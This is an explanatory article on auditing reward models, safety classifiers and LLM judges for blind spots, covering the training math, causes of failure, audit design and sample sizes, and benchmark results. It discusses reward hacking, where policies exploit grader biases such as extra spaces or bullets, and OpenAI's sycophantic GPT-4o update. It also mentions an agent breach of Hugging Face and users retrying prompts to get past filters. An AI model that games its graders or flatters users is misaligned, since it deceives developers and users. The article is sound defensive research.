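# Auditing reward models and safety classifiers for failures they were not trained to detect

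## What learned graders are and why they miss failures

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is an openly available reward model, a language model retrained to score answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that it often scores an answer higher when extra spaces are added between the words, although it ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models.

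A language model in training writes far more answers than people could read, so developers use other models for most of the grading. A *learned grader* is any trained model that scores or labels another model's output. Reward models are one type. A *safety classifier*, or guard model, labels a prompt, an answer or an action as allowed or harmful, often by category. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. All of them stand in for the *true reward*, the quality that developers want but cannot write down as a formula. A *blind spot* is a kind of failure that a grader misses, or even rewards, because its training did not cover it. Auditing a grader means looking for its blind spots and measuring them.

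### How developers build a grader

Training a reward model starts with a labeller comparing two answers to a prompt and marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking the latest sources. The labeller preferred the longer answer.

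Developers then take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of prompt and answer into a single number, r. To fit that number to the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a person picks one item over another:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

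The predicted chance that a labeller picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives an even chance. If A leads by 2, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so the fitted model predicts that 88 labellers in 100 would pick A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives the training loss for each labelled pair, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With A ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the labeller picked A and about 2.13 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

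The label records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. Some labellers also mark how much better the preferred answer is, but Lambert reports that developers most often discard this and keep only the preference. An answer rejected for a dangerous medical error can then get the same label as one rejected for a clumsy sentence.

A safety classifier starts from a written policy. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and, for prompts only, attempts to override the model's instructions. The Qwen team split the policy into finer topics, collected seed prompts for each and used language models to generate more. They paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones ("How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake") so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Models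 with safety training rarely write anything harmful, so the team took unsafe answers from base models that lack it. Several Qwen language models then voted on labels for unlabelled examples, and their votes reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.9 on a validation set labelled by people. The team fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples to answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and to name a category.

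Some classifiers instead compute a separate score for each category. The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) scores seven categories, each with a default threshold of 0.5. It returns "safe" when no score passes its threshold, so "safe" means only that it detected none of those seven categories.

An LLM judge needs no grading data of its own. Someone writes instructions, adds a question and two answers, and reads the verdict. The prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, includes instructions to consider accuracy and depth, among other things, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Developers can therefore change what a judge looks for by editing a paragraph, while a reward model would need new comparisons and a classifier new labels, but the judge may not follow the edited instructions.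 Judges also tend to share their errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models whether a news article supported its summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models respond to similar features of the text, which makes one judge a weak check on another.

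### Three uses, and what optimisation does

Developers use graders in training, selection and deployment. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* (the language model under training) writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n answers to one prompt and the developers keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. In deployment, a safety classifier filters what users send and what the model sends back. One grader can do several of these jobs. The Qwen group used Qwen3Guard as a feedback signal in training and built a second version that checks each token of an answer as the model produces it.

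Reinforcement learning on the raw score tends to go wrong, because the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues warn. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the policy, π_ref for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The training objective is then to maximise

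average of r(x, y) over answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, so the new policy π* is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward / β). For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on the policy π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

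This means multiplying the probability of every answer the starting model might write by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaling. As an invented example, suppose a starting model puts extra spaces into one answer in a thousand, and the reward model gives such answers 2 points more than ordinary ones of the same quality. With β = 1, the odds of extra spaces rise by a factor of e^2, about 7, and they appear in 0.7% of answers. With the same reward model and β = 0.25, the factor is e^8, almost 3,000, and extra spaces appear in about 75% of answers.

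*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from a grader or test without doing what its designers meant it to measure. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the multiplication above is enough to produce reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which researchers planted one bias at a time in an LLM judge (towards certain words, a format, a tone or self-praise), trained policies on its scores, and tracked a clean reward alongside them. When hacking occurred, the biased score kept rising after a certain step while the clean one levelled off or fell. Hacking did not appear in two of the eight settings, and the researchers guess that the policy showed the rewarded behaviour too rarely to give training much to reinforce. The formula still holds at the exact optimum, where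 even a very rare answer gets its full multiplier, but a finite training run can only reinforce answers that the policy happens to write.

### Why comparisons do not pin down the true reward

Whether enough preference data would prevent such errors is a question of *identifiability*, a term from statistics. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons generated by it would contain enough information to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

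The Bradley-Terry model does well on this test under ideal conditions, with exhaustive data and labellers who choose as the formula assumes. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the predicted choices either. The absolute level of the reward therefore cannot be determined from comparisons. This is harmless, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the added amount in the optimal policy. Problems arise when the data or the labellers don't meet the ideal conditions.

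Real data are far from exhaustive. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are meaningful only for comparing answers, or features of answers, that similar training comparisons connect. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair has one more correct fact and 50 more words than the other, and labellers pick it 88% of the time. A reward of 2 points per correct fact fits these data perfectly, but so does 2 points per 50 words, or 1 point per correct fact plus 1 point per 50 words. If a policy then adds 500 words to an answer but no facts, the answer would score 0, 20 or 10 points higher under the three rewards, respectively. Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The pair about the South African president has the same ambiguity, because the preferred answer was correct but also longer and more cautious.

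Labellers depart from the formula as well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a labeller who attends to some differences more than others and falls back on a default when not attending. The log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are then

attention(i, j) × (value(i) − value(j)) + default(i, j)

The paper proves that for any candidate set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. This result allows every pair of answers its own default, and a researcher who could justify tighter limits would learn more from the data. But even if all defaults are set to zero, the choices determine only which answer is better and not by how much, because a large difference with little attention produces the same choices as a small difference with more attention.

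The optimal policy depends exponentially on the gaps between rewards, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that perfectly consistent comparisons would reveal only the order of the answers, and that information about the size of the gaps comes from noise, meaning how often people choose the worse option. If people choose it out of haste rather than because the options are close, the fitted gaps are wrong.

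### Four causes of blind spots

**The labels never covered the failure.** This is the usual cause in safety classifiers, because their labels follow a list of harms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on a guard model trained on synthetic data, acknowledges that the model's coverage can be only as complete as its list of harms is detailed. Coverage can also be very uneven within a list. The training data for the guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) include 7,621 rows labeled cybercrime and 31 labeled Nazi propaganda. Most of the unsafe rows have no category label, so they may include more propaganda examples that can't be counted from the labels. Default labels can hide gaps too. For *GLiGuard* (2026), a language model sorted the unsafe examples into 14 harm categories, but every example already marked safe was labeled "benign" without being checked again. In other cases, the category's definition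 excludes the failure. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 safety taxonomies, reports that the self-harm category of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 covers "Responses that enable, encourage, or endorse acts of intentional self-harm". This definition leaves out a child's own message that reveals danger.

**The labellers could not see the failure.** The data contains the right kind of example, but with the wrong label. A labeller who does not know the subject, or has only a minute per pair, will miss a false citation or a subtle bug. Training on such labels rewards whatever looks right. The known results listed by Wang and colleagues include answers that convince people more without being more accurate. Collecting more labels from the same people under the same conditions only makes the grader copy their mistakes more exactly.

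**A surface feature was correlated with quality in the data.** *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search for such features in RewardBench 2. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer (odds ratio 161), and in the mathematics section, a teacherly opening predicted it. Because RewardBench 2 is a test set, a grader that had learned little beyond these cues could still score some points on it. Better training has not eliminated the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence.

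A feature can also be correlated with quality in the policy's own answers, so that selection favors it even when the grader is not at fault. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models gave lower average scores to answers containing the keyword "AI" than to nearly identical answers without it. In best-of-n selection, however, all four gave higher average scores to answers with the keyword, because the policy wrote better answers when it used it. An auditor who tested only the nearly identical answers would have correctly found no bias toward the keyword in any of the four models, but selection would still have made the keyword more common.

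**Optimisation produces answers unlike any in the data.** A grader may be accurate on everything its developers collected but wrong about what a policy writes after thousands of updates to raise its score. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch, in which the grader has low error on the data but the policy trained with it has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best achievable true reward. They trace the mismatch mainly to the shift in the distribution of answers during training. They also show that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but no fixed error rate is low enough for every problem, so a developer cannot rely on reaching a set benchmark score.

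A failure often has more than one of these causes. Extra spaces were presumably rare in the comparisons used to train the Skywork model, so the labels provided little information about them, and they become common only when someone edits the answers or optimises against the model. Each cause still needs a different remedy. A missing category needs new labels, an error that labellers didn't see needs better-equipped labellers, and a misleading correlation needs comparison pairs in which it does not hold. For answers that only optimisation produces, someone has to optimise against the grader and inspect the results.

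### Two distributions

An *audit distribution* is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which people test a grader. A *policy-induced distribution* is what a policy produces after it has been optimised against that grader. Both terms come from Lamparth and colleagues, who define the second as D(x) × π(y | x), which means drawing a prompt x from the usual mix D and then an answer y from the policy π.

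An auditor tests the invented reward model from before, which gives 2 extra points for extra spaces, on 1,000 answers from the starting model. About one of them has extra spaces. If the reward model is wrong about only that answer, its error rate is 0.1%, which the auditor would probably put down to noise. A developer then uses the reward model to train a policy with β = 0.25. Three in four of the policy's answers have extra spaces, so the reward model's error rate rises to 75% even though its weights haven't changed.

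Training amplifies a blind spot in a reward model. Each round of optimisation raises both the share of answers with the undetected flaw and the score. Best-of-n selection does the same on a smaller scale. If flawed answers always score highest, choosing the best of 100 samples raises the rate of flawed answers from one in a thousand to about 9.5%, the chance that at least one of the hundred has the flaw.

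A deployed filter, unlike a reward model used in training, does not change the model behind it. If the model writes a kind of harmful answer that the filter was not trained to detect once in a thousand times, and the filter misses all of them, the rate that gets through stays at one in a thousand. That can still be worse than a flaw that training makes more common, since a single set of usable weapon instructions matters more than any number of badly spaced paragraphs. The rate also stays steady only while users do not adapt. People who want the harmful answer can rephrase and retry until something passes, searching by hand for the filter's misses as an optimiser would. A team that trains a policy on a classifier's verdicts and then filters with the same classifier is in a worse position, because the training favours the harmful answers that the filter will pass.

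## Planning an audit: scope, reference judgements and sample size

### What to test first

An auditor can predict many of a grader's blind spots by comparing its specification with the record of what its training labels covered. The specification is the written policy or product rules that set out what the grader should value or forbid. Testing should start with whatever is in the specification that the labels did not cover.

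OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen when nobody tests a written requirement. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and one of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no deployment evaluation tracked it.

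General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this comparison. Gehrmann argues that they are less useful because reward models are tied to the policies of the organisations that build them. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that two popular benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, mostly test whether answers are correct.

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances trains a reward model for its support chatbot. Company policy requires six behaviours, but the labelling instructions mentioned only four of them. The auditor goes through the 10,000 training comparisons and counts, for each behaviour, those in which only one answer complies.

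| Required behaviour | In the labelling instructions? | Pairs that differ on it | Labellers chose the compliant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question asked | Yes | 4,200 | 88% |
| States the returns policy correctly | Yes | 3,100 | 84% |
| Stays polite | Yes | 1,900 | 71% |
| Keeps other customers' details private | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Promises no unauthorised compensation | No | 600 | 38% |
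| Passes reports of danger to a person | No | 0 | – |

Compensation and danger reports are the first targets. No pair differs on danger reports, so the grader's scores there depend on whatever it generalised from other examples. On compensation, labellers picked the unauthorised promise in 62% of pairs, presumably because it looked generous, so the grader has probably learned to reward such promises. Privacy should come next. The instructions mentioned it, but 12 pairs are very little to learn from.

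The last two columns use a distinction from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). A dataset's *measurable preferences* are the features on which paired answers differ, and its *expressed preferences* are the features that predict which answer labellers chose. The paper's method finds both without needing a list of features in advance. It summarises numerically how the two answers in each pair differ, then uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents each summary as a combination of a few recurring features) to extract 32 features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates the feature's effect on the label, controlling for answer length.

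Labelling instructions alone are a weak guide to coverage. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both used the same instruction, which was to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers differed in content, because one model was prompted for four answers with diverse values. Labels can also conflict directly with a policy. In votes from the public comparison site LMArena, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point drop in an answer's predicted win rate. These are correlations, but as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause the labellers' choices.

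Adding the two missing rules to the grader's prompt would probably not close the gap. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that conventional reward models often struggle to follow explicit principles they weren't trained on.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

To count errors, the auditor needs a standard to compare the grader's judgements with. A script can check some behaviours, such as whether a quoted returns period matches the company's policy. Checks like this are the most dependable standard, but they cover only part of most specifications. Deciding whether a message about a smoking toaster is a report of danger requires a person who knows the policy, or a model used in that person's place.

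Human annotators also make mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists several: annotators interpret words like "helpful" differently, rely on surface features when short of time, and give ratings that mean little when they have to answer while unsure. The protocol in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against some of these. Annotators compared two answers on a short criterion, without seeing model names or automatic scores, and could reply "tie" or "cannot judge". *RLBFF* kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed. This removes many labelling errors but also the ambiguous cases, so an error rate measured on the remaining labels applies only to clear cases.

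An LLM judge is cheap enough to check tens of thousands of verdicts, but if it learned from data similar to the grader's, it may make the same mistakes, which the audit then records as agreement. Suppose the judge and the grader each give the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of answers and they disagree on 18%. If the judge instead repeats six in ten of the grader's errors, both are wrong on 6% and they disagree on only 8%. The more mistakes they share, the lower the error rate that an auditor who trusts the judge will report for the grader. In the second case the auditor would report 8%, and half of those reported errors would be the judge's own mistakes.

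That second case corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, although the three models come from different companies and each was right more than 90% of the time. The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. A strong judge may therefore be a fair check on a small grader, though probably less so if the developers trained that grader on a strong model's labels.

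*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but could not determine whether shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human raters was responsible.

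Using several judges helps where their errors differ. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence n judges provide with

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4. Where judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so the auditor should have people review those items. Unanimous verdicts also need checking, because in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

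A random human subsample, drawn from all the items and not only the disputed ones, exposes these shared errors and allows a correction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain the method:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate) on the subsample

Suppose the judge finds errors in 4% of 10,000 verdicts. On a separate random sample of 500, it finds errors in 3.6% and experts find them in 6.8%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Adding that difference to the original 4% gives a corrected rate of 7.2%.

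Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction of this kind can at most halve the number of trusted human labels needed. They also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still give a misleading estimate of the error rate. If a judge agrees with the truth on 95% of items and the grader's real error rate is 5%, the error rate measured with that judge could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

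### How much access the audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers to carry out three audit tasks, varying the number of queries, the size of the classifier and how much of the target model the classifier could access. They found that the value of access depends heavily on the audit question. None of the targets was a reward model or a safety classifier, so the results are at most suggestive for graders.

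With *scores only*, an auditor can submit answers and read their scores, which is enough to measure failure rates, test edited answers and run best-of-n selection. Of the three tasks, the closest to measuring a failure rate was estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, since both are properties of outputs. More queries reduced the error in that estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the classifier was reasonably large, while access to internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

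Scores are less useful if the auditor cannot trust them. In another task from Goyal and colleagues, the classifier had to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Success was measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed near 0.5 however many queries the classifier had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding hidden layers raised it more. An outside auditor who receives results from the developer should at least ask for raw scores, and preferably run the grader independently.

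Access to the *training data* lets auditors make counts like those in the table. It may also help them explain odd behaviour. In a blind auditing game, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed.

With *weights and activations*, the auditor can run the grader without query limits, calculate which changes to an answer would raise its score, and train probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations). In Goyal and colleagues' third task, detecting lies by language models, reading a single hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a slightly higher AUROC than 3,000 transcripts without it (0.92 against 0.90).

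Access to the *training run* includes the policy's saved checkpoints, its answers during training, and every reward signal with its weight. An auditor needs these to see how the grader affected the policy. OpenAI's early assessment of the sycophantic update was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An auditor who tested only the thumbs-up signal could have found its bias, but could not have determined whether the other signals outweighed it.

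The parties should put these terms in writing, along with the auditor's right to publish. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### How many trials

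For the appliance company's reward model, a trial can be a pair of answers to a customer who reports danger, one of which passes the report to a person. The grader fails if it scores the other answer higher. Suppose it passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

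(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 trials with no failures give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

The formula assumes independent trials. If the auditor writes ten scenarios and has a model paraphrase each one 30 times, the 300 results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the effective-number formula gives about 19 independent trials and a bound of roughly 15%. Votes from several judges on one item are not independent trials either. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of answers, each time using ten judges' votes on 100 pairs. In 28% of these comparisons for one category of prompts, the difference was significant when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent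 but not when they treated each pair as one trial.

The formula also assumes that the reference judge detects every failure. If the judge misses 60% of the grader's errors, it detects failures at only 40% of their true rate, so 300 trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of 2.5% on the true rate instead of 1%.

Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. In the earlier extra-spaces example, a sample of 300 answers from the starting model would contain no flawed answer about 74% of the time, even though training later makes the flaw common. Performance can also drop on new kinds of material, even without optimisation. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' study averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types.

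Testing many attributes raises the chance of false alarms. An auditor who checks 40 possible biases at the usual 5% significance level should expect two false alarms even if the grader has none of the biases, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.00125. Movva and colleagues use it to decide which feature descriptions to keep. The stricter threshold makes small real biases easier to miss, so testing more attributes requires more trials for each (the section on controlled edits gives the paired significance test itself). *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a looser filter, keeping effects that have the same sign in two halves of the data. Pure noise would pass this filter half the time, so it is better suited to finding possible biases than to confirming them.

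The same correction applies to clean results. For all six bounds on the support grader to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only a 5%/6 chance of error, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials from 3/n to about 4.8/n. Bounding every failure rate at 1% then takes about 480 clean trials per behaviour instead of 300.

### What would block the grader

Before testing begins, the auditor and the developer should agree on which results would stop them from using the grader. If they wait until afterwards, they will usually have some good results to weigh against the bad ones. Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, its offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It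 has since committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from proxy measurements or qualitative signals.

For the support grader, one rule might be to block all use if it fails any of 480 danger-report trials, and another to block its use in training if it prefers unauthorised promises in more than 2% of pairs. The numbers depend on how much harm a failure would do. Fluri and colleagues' result implies that passing these tests does not make the grader safe to optimise against.

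The reference judge needs a threshold too. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that a small judge failed an agreement test against a stronger one, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.388. The small judge made 61 false negatives for every false positive. The researchers replaced it with another model, which they used only for rough sorting.

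The auditor should set aside a test set that nobody uses for repair. If developers add the failed test items to the training data, the grader may learn those items without learning the behaviour. Choosing between repairs by their test scores also makes the chosen repair look better than it is. Suppose a team tests 20 repaired versions, each with a true error rate of 5%, on the same 300 items. If their errors fall independently, the versions will average 15 errors, but the best-scoring one will make about 8, and the team will report an error rate of 2.7% instead of 5%. Goyal and colleagues' contour plots have a mild form of this problem because they show the best test-set score from 64 runs, but the line plots show averages.

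The practical arrangement is to split the items into a development set and a final test set before any testing begins. Paraphrases of one scenario have to stay in the same set, or the development set will contain near copies of the final test items. Developers can study the development set as often as they like, while someone outside the repair team holds the final test set and runs it once, on the version the company intends to use. If that version fails and the team uses the results to fix it, those items become development data and the next final test needs new ones.

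## Benchmark accuracy and trial optimisation

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark. Each item has a prompt, one better answer and one or more worse ones. The reward model scores every answer, and accuracy is the share of items on which the better answer scores highest. The test is quick (an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes to score RewardBench 2), but it covers only answers that someone else collected. In a trial optimisation, which takes longer, the auditor uses the reward model's scores to select answers or train a policy, then measures whether quality rose along with the score.

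### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the widely used RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts covering six skills. They tested whether scores on the new benchmark predict how useful a reward model will be.

| Skill | Prompts | What makes the better answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
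| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

About 70% of the prompts are new and come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The team checked them for overlap with twenty common language model evaluations. Older benchmarks often took their prompts from such evaluations, which makes it hard to tell whether a reward model predicts a policy's results or was just exposed to the same questions before.

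Some of the wrong answers in the factuality items came from models that had made unprompted mistakes, and others came from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected the inserted errors more easily. An auditor who tests a grader only on inserted errors will therefore probably overrate it.

In five of the six skills, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the sixth, ties, the reward model has to rank every correct answer above every wrong one, and it scores higher if the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The six skills count equally in the total although they have different numbers of items, so one instruction-following item affects the total as much as three focus items.

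Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop probably comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. When Malik and colleagues published their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led with 84.1 overall, scoring 98.4 on focus and 66.3 on precise instructions. The same model gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between words, a flaw that none of the benchmark's six skills covers.

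The team first tested what the benchmark scores predict by using best-of-16 selection. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, and the team took the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected. The team deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model hardly mattered.

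The results for reinforcement learning were quite different. The team trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and averaged each policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
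| Three deliberately poor ones of the same kind | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, but trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but among the nine reward models in the top row, the score made no visible difference. The reward model scoring 68.7 produced a policy scoring 59.8, and the one scoring 49.8 produced a policy scoring 60.2. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, yet PPO with the highest-scoring of them barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were trained differently after that. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They repeated the runs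 with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap, but they do not establish how the mismatch harms training.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two graders with nearly equal benchmark scores. Both were *generative reward models*, which write out a rationale before choosing between two answers. One was Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge, and the other was RRM-32B, a specialised model more than twice its size.

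| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

(The RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with leaderboard scores, because Lai and colleagues left out the ties items and split each remaining item into three pairs.)

They then used each grader to train a Qwen3-8B policy under identical settings. Each policy earned +1 when its grader judged its answer better than a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

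Lai and colleagues propose *spurious correctness* as the explanation, meaning that a grader picks the right answer for a wrong reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and gives its advice as a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. The grader correctly picks the kind answer, but because of its bullets. This choice counts as correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained on the same grader can then earn reward by adding bullets, whether or not its answers are kind.

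Gemini 3 Pro checked the grader's rationales in three steps. It first wrote a reference rationale for each item, either by explaining the known correct label or by merging the comments of several human reviewers. It then picked out from that reference the decisive differences between the answers, such as a calculation error. Finally, it checked whether the grader's rationale named them. A vague remark that one answer was "more detailed" did not count.

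On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was wider on the other two benchmarks (59.0% against 40.0%, and 62.4% against 36.9%). Multiplying accuracy by the share of sound rationales gives a *fidelity score*, the percentage of items on which both the verdict and the reason are right:

RRM-32B: 88.5% × (1 − 0.367) ≈ 56.0%
Qwen3-14B: 87.9% × (1 − 0.201) ≈ 70.2%

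Across the graders that Lai and colleagues used for training, the fidelity score correlated with the policy's later performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy.

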